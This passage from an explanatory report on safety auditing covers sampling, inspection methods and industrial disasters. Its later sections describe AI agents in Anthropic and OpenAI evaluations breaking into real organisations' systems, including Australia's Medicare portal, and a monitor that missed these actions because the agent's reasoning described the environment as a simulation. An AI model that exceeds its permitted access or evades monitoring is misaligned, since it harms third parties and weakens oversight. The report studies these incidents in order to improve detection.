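"95% confidence" means that if the defect rate were that high, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including a bad permit. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the permits are in order. To judge the plant, a director still has to combine this figure with the starting estimate and the chance that the auditors would recognise and report what they saw.

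The formula also assumes a large stock of items. If a plant has 50 gas detectors and one is dead, the defect rate is 2%, and the formula gives a sample of 149, which is more detectors than the plant has. The auditors would have to test 48 of the 50 for a 95% chance of including the dead one, so they may as well test them all.

One bad permit in a sample of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Auditors will usually learn more by finding out why that permit was bad and looking for the same cause elsewhere than by estimating the rate more precisely.

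### Which items to examine

The arithmetic works only if every permit had the same chance of being selected. Suppose a plant issues 600 permits a year on the day shift and 400 at night. The day permits are all sound, but a quarter of the night permits are defective because nobody is on site to check the isolations, so 10% of all the permits are defective.

| How the auditors choose 30 permits | Chance of missing every defect |
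|---|---|
| All from the day shift | 100% |
| At random from the whole year | about 4% |
| 15 from the day shift and 15 from the night shift, at random | about 1% |
| All from the night shift, at random | less than 0.1% |

An auditor who works office hours and takes the permits on the supervisor's desk will get the result in the first row. The auditor might still report that 30 clean permits rule out a defect rate above 9.5%. The true rate is 10%, but the auditor could have read every day permit without finding a defect.

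Random sampling from the whole year is the right choice when auditors want to state a rate for the plant or don't know where the trouble might be. But it can miss a small but dangerous group. If only 20 of the 1,000 permits were for work on the chlorine unloading line, a random sample of 30 would probably include none of them.

Stratified sampling prevents this. The auditors divide the items into groups, such as day and night, employees and contractors, or routine and emergency work, and sample at random within each. They can still estimate an overall rate if they weight each result by the group's size. Stratifying suits most permit audits because the groups that might differ are usually obvious.

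With judgement-based sampling, auditors pick the items they think most likely to be bad. An experienced auditor might ask for the permits for jobs that ran across a shift change, since two crews had to share the information. If 60% of those permits were defective, checking five would give a 99% chance of finding a bad one. Such a sample is the fastest way to test a suspicion, but it can't show what percentage of permits are defective across the whole plant, and it finds only the kinds of problems the auditor thought of. An auditor with time for 40 permits could reasonably choose 15 by judgement and spread the other 25 across the groups at random.

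Thirty permits can also contain much less information if only a few supervisors signed them. Suppose three supervisors signed ten each, and each supervisor either always checks the isolations or never does. The auditors then have only three independent observations. If all three are clean, the auditors can rule out only that more than about 63% of supervisors skip the check. Taking two permits from each of 15 supervisors would be better.

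### What to do on site

Choosing permits at random helps little if the auditor then checks only the signatures. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021) advises auditors to focus on actual practices, such as whether operators follow their procedures.

At the chlorine plant, the auditor watches a whole delivery, from the arrival of the rail car to the removal of the hose, with the written procedure in hand. The auditor notes each departure from it and asks about it afterwards, since the procedure may be unworkable. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so a faultless delivery is weaker evidence than a bad one. But familiarity is hard to fake. If the operator has to search for the key to the emergency cabinet, or two workers disagree about which valve to close first, they probably don't often do the job as written.

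The auditor should also test whether the equipment works. IChemE describes a chemical plant where about 11 tonnes of highly toxic methyl mercaptan escaped in November 2014 and killed four workers. An external audit in 2007 had found the plant's gas detection system to be in conformance "simply because it existed". On the day of the release, the detectors sounded, but the alarm levels were above the exposure limit and nobody passed the alarms on to the workers. An auditor could have exposed both problems by releasing test gas at one sensor and watching who reacted and how.

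More time alone didn't help at that plant. Between 2012 and 2014, it completed other audits that lasted five times as long as the external one, but these didn't lead it to correct the deficiencies that contributed to the deaths either.

Another method is to trace records in both directions. The auditor can take a signed valve test and check the gate log to see whether the technician was on site that day, and the valve's sensor data to see whether it moved. This exposes false records. The auditor can find missing records by starting from the plant, picking something that someone has visibly worked on, such as a pipe joint with a new gasket, and looking for the permit. Even a large random sample from the permit file would miss these jobs, because the file contains only jobs for which someone wrote a permit.

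Workers often know which of these checks would fail. The auditor should choose people from the shift roster, including contractors, instead of accepting the manager's choices, and should talk to them without a manager in the room. The auditor should ask "What happened the last time the detector went off?" instead of "Do you follow the procedure?", which invites a yes. Speaking to at least a dozen people makes it harder for a manager to work out who said what. If a worker mentions a valve that sticks, the auditor can test the valve and report the result without mentioning the worker.

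### Permits on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. The fires that followed killed 167 men. The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, sat for 180 days and heard from most of the survivors.

Cullen concluded that the gas came from a pump that the crew should not have started. As The Press and Journal explains, a safety valve was away for checking and a metal disc was in its place. The operators didn't know this because of failures in the shift handover and the permit system. Work on the pump and work on the valve had separate permits, and BTW Media, summarising Cullen's findings, says that the platform had no reliable way of linking them. Staff could keep suspended permits outside the control room, and those in charge of a job didn't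 always leave their copy at the worksite.

An auditor who reviewed 30 completed permits might well have found nothing wrong with any of them. The danger came from how two permits related to each other, and it could exist even if both were filled out correctly. An auditor could have found it by going to the control room at a shift change, picking a pump that was out of service and asking the incoming operator what was missing from it. The auditor could then have walked to the pump to check the answer.

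This would not have taken a large sample either. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that Cullen told a conference in 2013 that the permit system was inadequate and, so far as it went, "had been habitually and frequently departed from". If "frequently" meant only one job in four, an auditor who watched ten random jobs would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one departure.

Yet the checks on the platform raised no alarm about permits. Cullen's report of November 1990 criticised senior managers for too readily taking the absence of reported problems as a sign that the system worked. Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988, the month before the disaster. Cullen accepted that they could only take samples, but thought their inspections too superficial to be of much use as a test of safety. The departures he described were so common that bad luck in choosing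 the sample is not a plausible excuse for missing them.

The firefighting equipment was also in poor condition. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that scale would have blocked a substantial number of the nozzles meant to spray water on a fire. This was a long-standing problem, so running water through a few nozzles should have revealed it. The diesel fire pumps were set to manual, so they could not start automatically. According to Rose's *Why safety audits fail*, which relays the account of a company that sells audit software, a 1983 audit had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were close to the water intakes. The auditors had therefore found the problem with the pumps, and the failure came after the audit.

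### Warnings and second records at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy, killed 29 miners. In a December 2011 report, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration concluded that a small methane fire had grown into a huge coal dust explosion because the company had let dust build up without spreading enough crushed limestone to keep it from exploding.

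US law forbids giving mines advance notice of inspections. At the Upper Big Branch mine, gate staff radioed that inspectors had arrived, and others phoned the warning underground. The inspectors needed time to travel from the mine entrance to the coal face, so foremen had a chance to correct or hide hazards first. A former superintendent later pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the inspectors. He admitted to such warnings and to having extra air sent to a place where inspectors were sampling the air. The sample may have been accurate, but it measured conditions that existed only because of the inspection.

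The investigators also found that the company kept two sets of records. Examiners had to enter hazards in an official book, which inspectors read, but the company's internal production and maintenance reports described hazards that were missing from that book. An inspector who sampled pages of the official book at random would have missed these hazards.

The agency had an interest in blaming concealment, since its own inspectors had been in the mine regularly. Despite the tricks, inspectors still saw that the mine was in poor condition and issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009. But advance warning of an inspection is most useful for hiding problems that people can fix temporarily, such as weak airflow, and at a coal mine some of those problems affect critical controls.

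A company needs accurate information to run its operations, so the reports that managers use to plan work are often better evidence than those they keep for inspectors. At the chlorine plant, an internal auditor could compare the valve's official test log with maintenance orders, purchases of spare parts and the notes that operators leave for the next shift. An outsider may need a court order to see these, but internal auditors can ask for them as part of the job. If the handover notes record a sticking valve on three nights in May and the official log shows a pass that month, the auditor should test the valve and ask who filled in the log.

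### When to arrive

An unannounced visit shows more of the plant's normal state, but the engineer who understands a particular valve may be on holiday, and staff may feel accused. A company can avoid most of these problems by announcing the week when auditors will interview specialists and review documents, and reserving the right to send two people at any hour in the preceding three months to watch a delivery or test a detector. The site manager should know that such visits happen but not when.

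The surprise also wears off quickly, because everyone on site may know about the audit within minutes of the auditors' arrival. Auditors should therefore begin with whatever people could most easily change, such as whether the standby operator is at the post or whether someone has switched off an alarm. They can leave worn pipes and last month's records until the afternoon. Two pairs of auditors who start at opposite ends of the plant can see more before the news spreads.

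Night visits are worth the inconvenience because fewer supervisors and engineers are present at night, and workers may have to decide for themselves about problems that a specialist would handle by day. If a plant receives a third of its chlorine at night, roughly a third of the deliveries that auditors watch should be at night too. Auditors who have visited only by day can't say much about night deliveries, whatever is in the log.

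### How an auditor's schedule changes what they record

Auditors also vary in how thoroughly they inspect, and some of the variation is predictable. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. It compared separate visits by the same inspector to the same premises, so lasting differences between inspectors or between premises can't alone explain the results.

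Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, or about 9% fewer on the fourth visit than on the first. They also recorded 5.07% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, though this result was no longer statistically significant when Ibanez and Toffel controlled for the hour of the day. Premises with worse records came, if anything, very slightly later in the day, which suggests that inspectors were not leaving the easy places until last.

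Inspectors also recorded 1.51% more violations for each additional violation at the previous establishment they visited. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors overlook real violations but don't invent them, which their interviews with inspectors supported. On that assumption, inspectors become more alert after a filthy kitchen and less alert after a run of clean ones. If the assumption is wrong, some of the increase could come from inspectors marking the same conditions more harshly.

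The later version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), estimates that inspectors would report 11% more violations if their schedules no longer made them less thorough and a bad previous visit had twice the effect. In a supplement, Ibanez and Toffel report this as an increase from 2.42 to 2.69 violations per inspection. They calculated the increase with a statistical model and didn't test it by changing inspectors' schedules.

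An inspector's familiarity with a site may have a larger effect. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. In the raw data, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Jin and Lee ruled out the explanations that restaurants had won over their regular inspectors and that agencies had assigned new inspectors selectively. This supports rotating some auditors, even where nobody doubts their honesty.

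These studies concern common and mostly modest violations in restaurants, so the percentages may not carry over to a chlorine plant. A loss of 9% would also be minor compared with the loss from reading a log instead of testing a valve. But it takes almost no extra effort to schedule the most important test first in the morning, leave an hour free at the end of the day, and send a rested pair of auditors on the night visit instead of the pair who have been working since eight.

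### Searching the logs of AI agents

When an AI agent works on a task, the lab can keep a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its commands and the responses from other systems. An auditor at a chemical plant would be glad to have such a record. But auditors may have to read a great many transcripts to find a dangerous run. If agents do something dangerous in one run in 10,000, auditors need 29,956 random runs for a 95% chance of including a dangerous one. If they recognise only half of the dangerous runs they read, they need about 59,900 for the same chance of recognising one. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 10,000 hours of reading, or more than five years' work for one person.

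Labs therefore use AI models to search the transcripts. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began a look-back review, a search of past records for incidents missed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which the company's Claude models might have had internet access. Anthropic found worrying transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began, and by the next day it had identified three incidents.

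In each of the three incidents, a model was attempting a practice exercise in a test environment that should have been sealed but was connected to the internet because of a configuration error. The model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular, the outside company that had built the environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The records had existed for up to three months, and two days of searching were enough to find the incidents.

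The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Anthropic would have needed to sample about 55,400 of the 141,006 runs at random for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. For the same chance of including all three incidents, it would have needed about 137,400, because two of the incidents consisted of a single run each. A sample can be enough to show that a barrier has failed, but a company that has to notify every victim needs to search everything.

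Even a review of "everything" covers only what is on the list, just as checking every permit cannot reveal a job done without one. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed those from a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a longer assessment of its models' behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine dates that disclosure to 9 September. The July review therefore missed the fourth incident, and rereading the 141,006 listed runs would not have found it.

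Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The wider list is an improvement, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A method with a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 5% of the time, so the result only rules out detection rates below about one half. The people who designed the search also knew about those four incidents. A planted-fault test, with a few dozen artificial transcripts of different kinds, would give a better estimate of the detection rate. And because the first scan looked for internet access, it could easily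 have missed harm an agent did entirely within the company's own network.

Reviewers also have to decide which parts of a transcript to believe. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event, on the incident that worried the company most. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, apparently because the agent kept describing the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. When the researchers showed the monitor only the commands and replies, it flagged about half. An auditor makes a similar mistake by accepting a signed permit without inspecting the pump.

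Discarding the reasoning would also be a mistake. In another of the incidents, the monitor caught the agent only because the agent had acknowledged the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when given the actions alone. A lab could have each transcript reviewed with and without the reasoning, and have a person read the ones where the two results differ.

Anthropic's account changed for the same reason. In July, it said that the models had believed they were in a simulation and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. By then it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In the most serious case, stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't clearly change what it did.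 The model abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the systems were real. The first account came from a quick reading, which was reasonable when there were victims to notify, but Anthropic shouldn't have used it as the explanation.

Auditors can also check the test environments themselves, which takes less work than reading transcripts. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, and the open connection was a fault in the environment, present before any agent started work. If a lab has 200 test environments, its auditors can test the barrier around each one from the inside, as in the earlier example. Those checks could find an open connection before it did any harm, while a sample of transcripts can find it only after an agent has used it. The checks would not reveal how an agent behaves once it is out, so the lab still needs to read transcripts,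 using both a random sample from every environment and a targeted search. The list of environments should come from the computers that ran them, not from the team that planned the tests.

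## Reporting findings and acting on them

People can die from a fault that auditors found and clearly reported if nobody repairs it. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. Auditors and internal reviewers had warned for the previous three years that the site was in serious trouble.

### What BP knew about Texas City

The accident happened while operators were restarting a unit that made high-octane petrol components. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, they pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for over three hours with its drain valve closed. The liquid, normally about six and a half feet deep, rose to 158 feet while a faulty gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. It overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel that received releases from the unit and vented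 straight into the air. Nearly a tanker truck's worth shot out of the drum in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the drum.

The investigators found warnings in every year from 2002 to 2005.

| Year | Who looked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The new refinery manager | Infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline" |
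| 2002 | BP staff, in two further studies | Serious concern about a major accident, and equipment problems clearly linked to a decade of maintenance cuts |
| 2003 | Safety auditors | Poor infrastructure, inadequate training, many overdue actions and doubts about resources |
| 2004 | BP's internal audit group in London | Common failings in 35 business units, including widespread tolerance of broken safety rules |
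| 2004 | A survey team | "An exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among staff |
| 2005 | The authors of the site's safety plan | A key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" |

Some warnings directly concerned the causes of the explosion. A BP hazard review in 2003 recommended a second control room operator during startups, but the refinery never provided one. In 2004, internal auditors found that many relief valves had lacked design calculations for nearly ten years. By the time of the explosion, a legally required study of the tower's relief system was 13 years overdue.

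BP shared the audits and studies with executives in London, including at least one member of its executive board. Its chief executive had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the refineries in 1999, and in 2004 executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25% from the next year's budgets. Carolyn Merritt, then chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP had partly carried out the second cut despite the audits (*Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, 2007). Spending at Texas City did rise between 2000 and 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergencies. In 2003, BP's auditors had described a "checkbook mentality", meaning that the refinery spent the money it had instead of working out what the risks required.

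BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. In *CSB*, an EHS Today news report on the investigation, BP spokesman Neil Chapman says the company's own inquiry did not identify budget decisions as root causes. Nobody can say exactly how much each cut contributed to the explosion. But three years before it, BP staff had blamed maintenance cuts for the refinery's condition, so it is hard to believe the budget made no difference.

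BP also set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, let BP check its report for factual errors but took sole responsibility for the content. The US Department of Energy (2007), summarising the report for its own staff, lists three criticisms of BP's safety audits: BP relied on internal auditors, the auditors concentrated on legal compliance instead of safety performance or industry best practice, and BP did not track deficiencies through to correction.

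At Texas City, the failure to track deficiencies looks the most damaging of the three. Internal reviewers there had been alarmingly frank, so more independent auditors might only have produced more reports that nobody acted on. But the panel examined five refineries, and auditors at the others may have been more timid.

The panel also found that BP combined data from its refineries as reports moved up the company, which hid problems at individual sites. It concluded that executives either had not received refinery-specific information or had not responded to it effectively. Better reports would help executives who didn't know about a problem, but wouldn't stop those who knew from cutting the budget anyway. At least one member of the executive board had received the audits, so the loss of detail in reports can't be the whole explanation.

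### From a finding to a verified repair

If auditors at the chlorine plant find that the shut-off valve jams half open against a full flow, they should tell the plant manager that day, before they start writing the report.

Companies should grade each audit finding by the major accident it could contribute to. A faulty valve may have hurt nobody and may be cheap to repair, but if it is the plant's last defence against a toxic release, it belongs in the top grade. A company that grades findings by the harm they have already done would rank the valve below a loose stair tread that sprained someone's ankle.

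Severity grades also make progress reports more informative. Merritt testified that Texas City's closure rate for process safety actions had fallen to 79% by 2004, and that the rate for actions from process incident investigations was only 33%. A 79% closure rate could be tolerable if the open actions concerned faded labels, but dangerous if they concerned relief valves.

Each finding then needs a deadline and a named owner who can order the work and pay for it, because nobody can ask "the maintenance department" why it missed a deadline. Managers can change often (Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003), so a new manager should also have to sign for every open finding at the handover. If the owner can't get the money, the finding should go to the executive who refused the funding, who then has to either provide it or accept the risk in writing.

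Until the valve is repaired, the plant has to restrict its operations. With the invented figures used earlier, a hose bursts once in 50 years, and every burst causes a major release if the valve doesn't work. If the plant keeps unloading during a 60-day repair, the chance of a major release is about 0.3%. If the repair slips for 13 years, as the relief study did at Texas City, the chance is about 23%. Stopping deliveries removes this risk immediately and gives the manager a strong reason to hurry. If the town's water treatment depends on the chlorine, the plant might instead fit a temporary second valve, which would also have to be tested.

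Somebody other than the owner should then check the repair on site by repeating the test that the valve failed. Texas City's computer system let maintenance staff close a work order even if they had repaired nothing. Supervisors there knew about problems with the tower's gauge, yet signed off equipment checks that had not been done. Consultants who reviewed BP's pipeline problems in Alaska in 2006 also found that staff had recorded actions as complete without carrying them out. The consultants partly blamed a lack of third-party verification. Merritt cited their work but noted that her own agency had not investigated the Alaskan events.

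A company with hundreds of closed findings can recheck all those that concern critical controls and a random sample of the others. If it samples 30 and finds that all were properly fixed, it can rule out a false closure rate above about 10%, but not a lower one.

Finally, the company should count repeat findings, including the same fault at other sites. The Baker panel thought that BP often corrected the immediate cause of a problem but not the underlying one. After two serious incidents in 1994, someone at Texas City raised an action to review whether the blowdown system was adequate, but nobody completed it. The refinery later investigated only three of eight known releases from the blowdown drum. A chart of repeat findings would have shown the drum appearing repeatedly.

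### How a 94% score can hide a failed valve

In the earlier example, the chlorine plant scored 95% with a broken valve. Its score could even rise in the year the valve fails. Suppose the audit has 50 items, each worth 2%, of which five are critical controls and the rest are documents and routine arrangements.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Critical controls that failed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 (the shut-off valve) |
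| Other items that failed | 4 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Score | 92% | 94% |
| Expected time between major releases | 5,000 years | 50 years |

The plant manager can truthfully report a two-point improvement in the score, even though a major release has become 100 times more likely.

The failed valve is even harder to notice at head office. If the company has nine other plants that each score 96%, the average across the ten is 95.8%. The valve is now one item in 500, and directors who see only the average can't tell that anything is wrong. The Baker panel described this kind of information loss at BP.

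Besides reporting critical controls separately, the company could withhold a site's score when one of these controls fails, until someone has verified the repair. Scores can still be useful for comparing how well sites handle training or record-keeping.

### Bonuses and bad news

A bonus tied to the audit score gives managers a reason to argue with auditors about every serious finding. Suppose auditors would report 60% of serious weaknesses, but managers persuade them to downgrade three in ten of those findings to minor ones. The share reported as serious falls to 42%. If a site had a 20% chance of a serious weakness before the audit, the chance after a clean result is 12.7%, instead of 9.1% without the downgrades. The company will also see fewer serious findings and may believe the bonus has made its sites safer.

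Safety counted for only 10% of pay plans in BP's refining and marketing business, and the recordable injury rate was the only measure of it. A manager who left a relief system unstudied would have lost nothing under that measure. Merritt testified that managers increased the site's performance bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004.

Removing safety from bonuses would leave managers rewarded only for output and low costs. A better option is to reward them for repairing serious weaknesses on time, with an auditor confirming each repair, and for reporting weaknesses before the auditors arrive. Managers might still propose very generous deadlines or report dozens of trivial faults, so somebody outside the site has to set the deadlines and grade how serious each weakness is.

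Directors can avoid being misled by averages if they ask specifically for bad news. Each quarter, they could request a list, by site, of every critical control that failed or missed a test, and of every repair request for such a control that an executive refused or postponed. If the list is empty, they should ask how many tests took place. They could also read the full audit report for one site chosen at random, since even an honest summary can give as positive a picture as the one that reached managers at Longford.

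It is also useful for directors to ask each site, "What is most likely to kill someone here in the next year?" Texas City's own safety plan for 2005 contained a frank answer. BP's directors would also have needed to understand the technical replies, and the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the company appoint a director with expertise in process safety. If directors punish the first manager who reports a failed valve, they probably won't hear about the next one.

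### A known problem at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, records minor injuries to seven passengers and a flight attendant.

Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the door plug so that others could repair some rivets. According to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*, nobody documented who had worked on the plug, and it left the factory without the bolts that should have secured it. Boeing had a procedure for recording removed parts so that staff would put the bolts back, but Good Morning America reports that only one of the 24 people on the door team had training and experience in removing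 a plug.

NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been ineffective in making Boeing deal with earlier "repetitive and systemic" departures from the procedure. It also judges that Boeing's voluntary safety management system was inadequate for the two years before the accident and did not identify risks proactively.

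The investigators' criticism of audits was aimed mainly at the regulator, the FAA. In their statement of probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *BOEING 737-9*, they blame Boeing's training, guidance and oversight and list the FAA's audit planning as a contributing factor, but they do not single out Boeing's internal auditors. The accident is therefore stronger evidence about what happens when nobody enforces a correction than about how well Boeing audited itself.

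*Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737*, an Associated Press story in Value the Markets, reports that the FAA conducted more than 50 audits a year of Boeing's manufacturing without clear standards for what they should cover. The agency routinely discarded inspection records after five years and didn't always use past records to plan new inspections. If inspectors found the same fault in 2015 and 2021, they could have mistaken it for a new one the second time. An organisation should therefore keep its list of findings for the life of the equipment or process, even if it discards the full reports.

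A company can test whether it has corrected a problem like this one. Retraining staff and rewriting the procedure don't show that people now record the parts they remove. As with permits, auditors should start from the work rather than the records. They could randomly choose 30 repairs that require removing a part and look for the removal record of each. If staff still failed to record one removal in ten, auditors would have only about a 4% chance of finding all 30 records.

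### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

When an AI lab finds that one of its agents has broken into someone else's system, it has to fix its safeguards and warn the system's owner. OpenAI was slow to give that warning in 2026, after one of its agents entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The agent was running on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, describes the task as research into government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but instead found a way to run commands on the portal's server.

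Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
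| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days, and found it only through a look-back review that it began after the Hugging Face attack in July. It then failed to act on the finding for another 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He told the hearing that it would have been better to warn them with partial information.

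Kwon was right to concede this. The flaw stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI documented it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Services Australia also had server logs that could help establish the facts. OpenAI had a great deal to check and eventually notified more than 100 organisations around the world, which is a good reason to send a short warning first and the details later.

Sending the report to a public inbox caused further delay. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia then took almost 36 hours to notice the email and graded the incident "low" in impact. That grade may have fairly described the harm, but an AI agent had broken into a government website while doing ordinary research,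 and other agencies with similar websites had an urgent reason to know.

The news also became more reassuring by the time it reached the responsible minister. OpenAI's email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings. A briefing for the minister on 18 September said there was no evidence that "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data" had been accessed, altered or deleted.

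Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and notifying affected organisations even before it fully understands an incident. He said this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. One prompt warning is encouraging, but it came while the company was under intense scrutiny. Publishing the dates when each incident happened, when OpenAI found it and when the victim learned of it would be a better test of whether its practice has changed.

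Several points remain disputed or unclear:

- **Whether the agent took credentials.** OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that it had accessed any. The later statement in IT-Online lists credentials among the things it retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the difference matters because stolen passwords or keys need replacing.
- **What happened at other websites.** In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describes the agents' contact with three other sites as "entirely normal". OpenAI's later account is less innocent. At one site, agents used an exposed access key, and at another they tried unsuccessfully to get past access controls.
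- **Whether Australia would have found out.** Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.
- **Whether anyone broke the law.** HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that no current law was broken. It also reports that police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation settles nothing.

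On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The length of any deadline was still undecided. The government did not release the review's findings, so the public can't see how the reviewers divided the blame for the delay between OpenAI and government agencies.

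## Having outsiders verify the result

Australian officials might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not told them. People outside a company usually depend on it to tell them when its controls fail, and external verification makes them less dependent.

### What an outsider can add

Outsiders may notice things that a company's own auditors overlook. Engineers at a chlorine plant, for example, may stop thinking of a bypass around a shut-off valve as temporary after walking past it for three years. Allford considers exposing such habits one of the most useful things an audit can do, along with challenging sites that reject ideas from elsewhere.

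An outsider also doesn't risk losing a promotion by upsetting the plant manager. People living nearby may believe an outsider's report that the plant is safe when they would doubt the same report from the plant's staff.

Trusting an outsider's clean result is reasonable only if the outsider would have found a problem. Suppose a plant has a 20% chance of a serious weakness, and its own auditors, who detect 60% of weaknesses, find none. The chance falls to 9.1%. If an outsider who catches half of what the internal auditors missed also finds nothing, it falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. If the outsider reads the same test logs and catches only one in twenty of the missed weaknesses, it falls only to 8.7%, even if the outsider is a well-known firm.

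Gyenes (2021), in *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits*, reports that one third-party audit and six self-audits failed to correct serious deficiencies at the plant that leaked methyl mercaptan in 2014. She notes that the external auditors had little time to analyse significant matters. Allford reports that members of the European Process Safety Centre doubt external audits achieve much in the long term unless the site also keeps assessing itself. That makes sense, because external auditors stay only a few days and equipment can deteriorate throughout the year.

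### Four separate choices

Audits called "independent" can differ widely in who selects the auditor, who pays, what access the auditor gets, and who checks the auditor's work. Anyone arranging or judging an audit should look at each of these separately.

| Choice | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks a firm | A regulator assigns one at random from a qualified list | Nobody on the list understands the hazard |
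| Payment | The company negotiates the price | A common fund pays a fixed fee that covers the work | The company offers a bribe or a later contract |
| Access | The company decides what to show | The auditor chooses the equipment, records, people and dates | The auditor doesn't know what to ask for |
| Checking | Nobody looks unless there is an accident | A second team repeats a random sample of the tests | Both teams use the same faulty method |

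With a common fund, the plants can still pay for the audits, for example through a levy that rises with the amount of chlorine they store, but no plant can withhold money from an auditor whose report it dislikes. The fee also has to be large enough to cover a proper test. If a realistic valve test takes two engineers three days, a fee that covers one afternoon will only pay for someone to read the log.

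Checking the auditor is the easiest of the four to forget. Major accidents are so rare that an auditor who approves dangerous plants may go a whole career without anyone finding out.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested changes to three of these choices in a large field experiment. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

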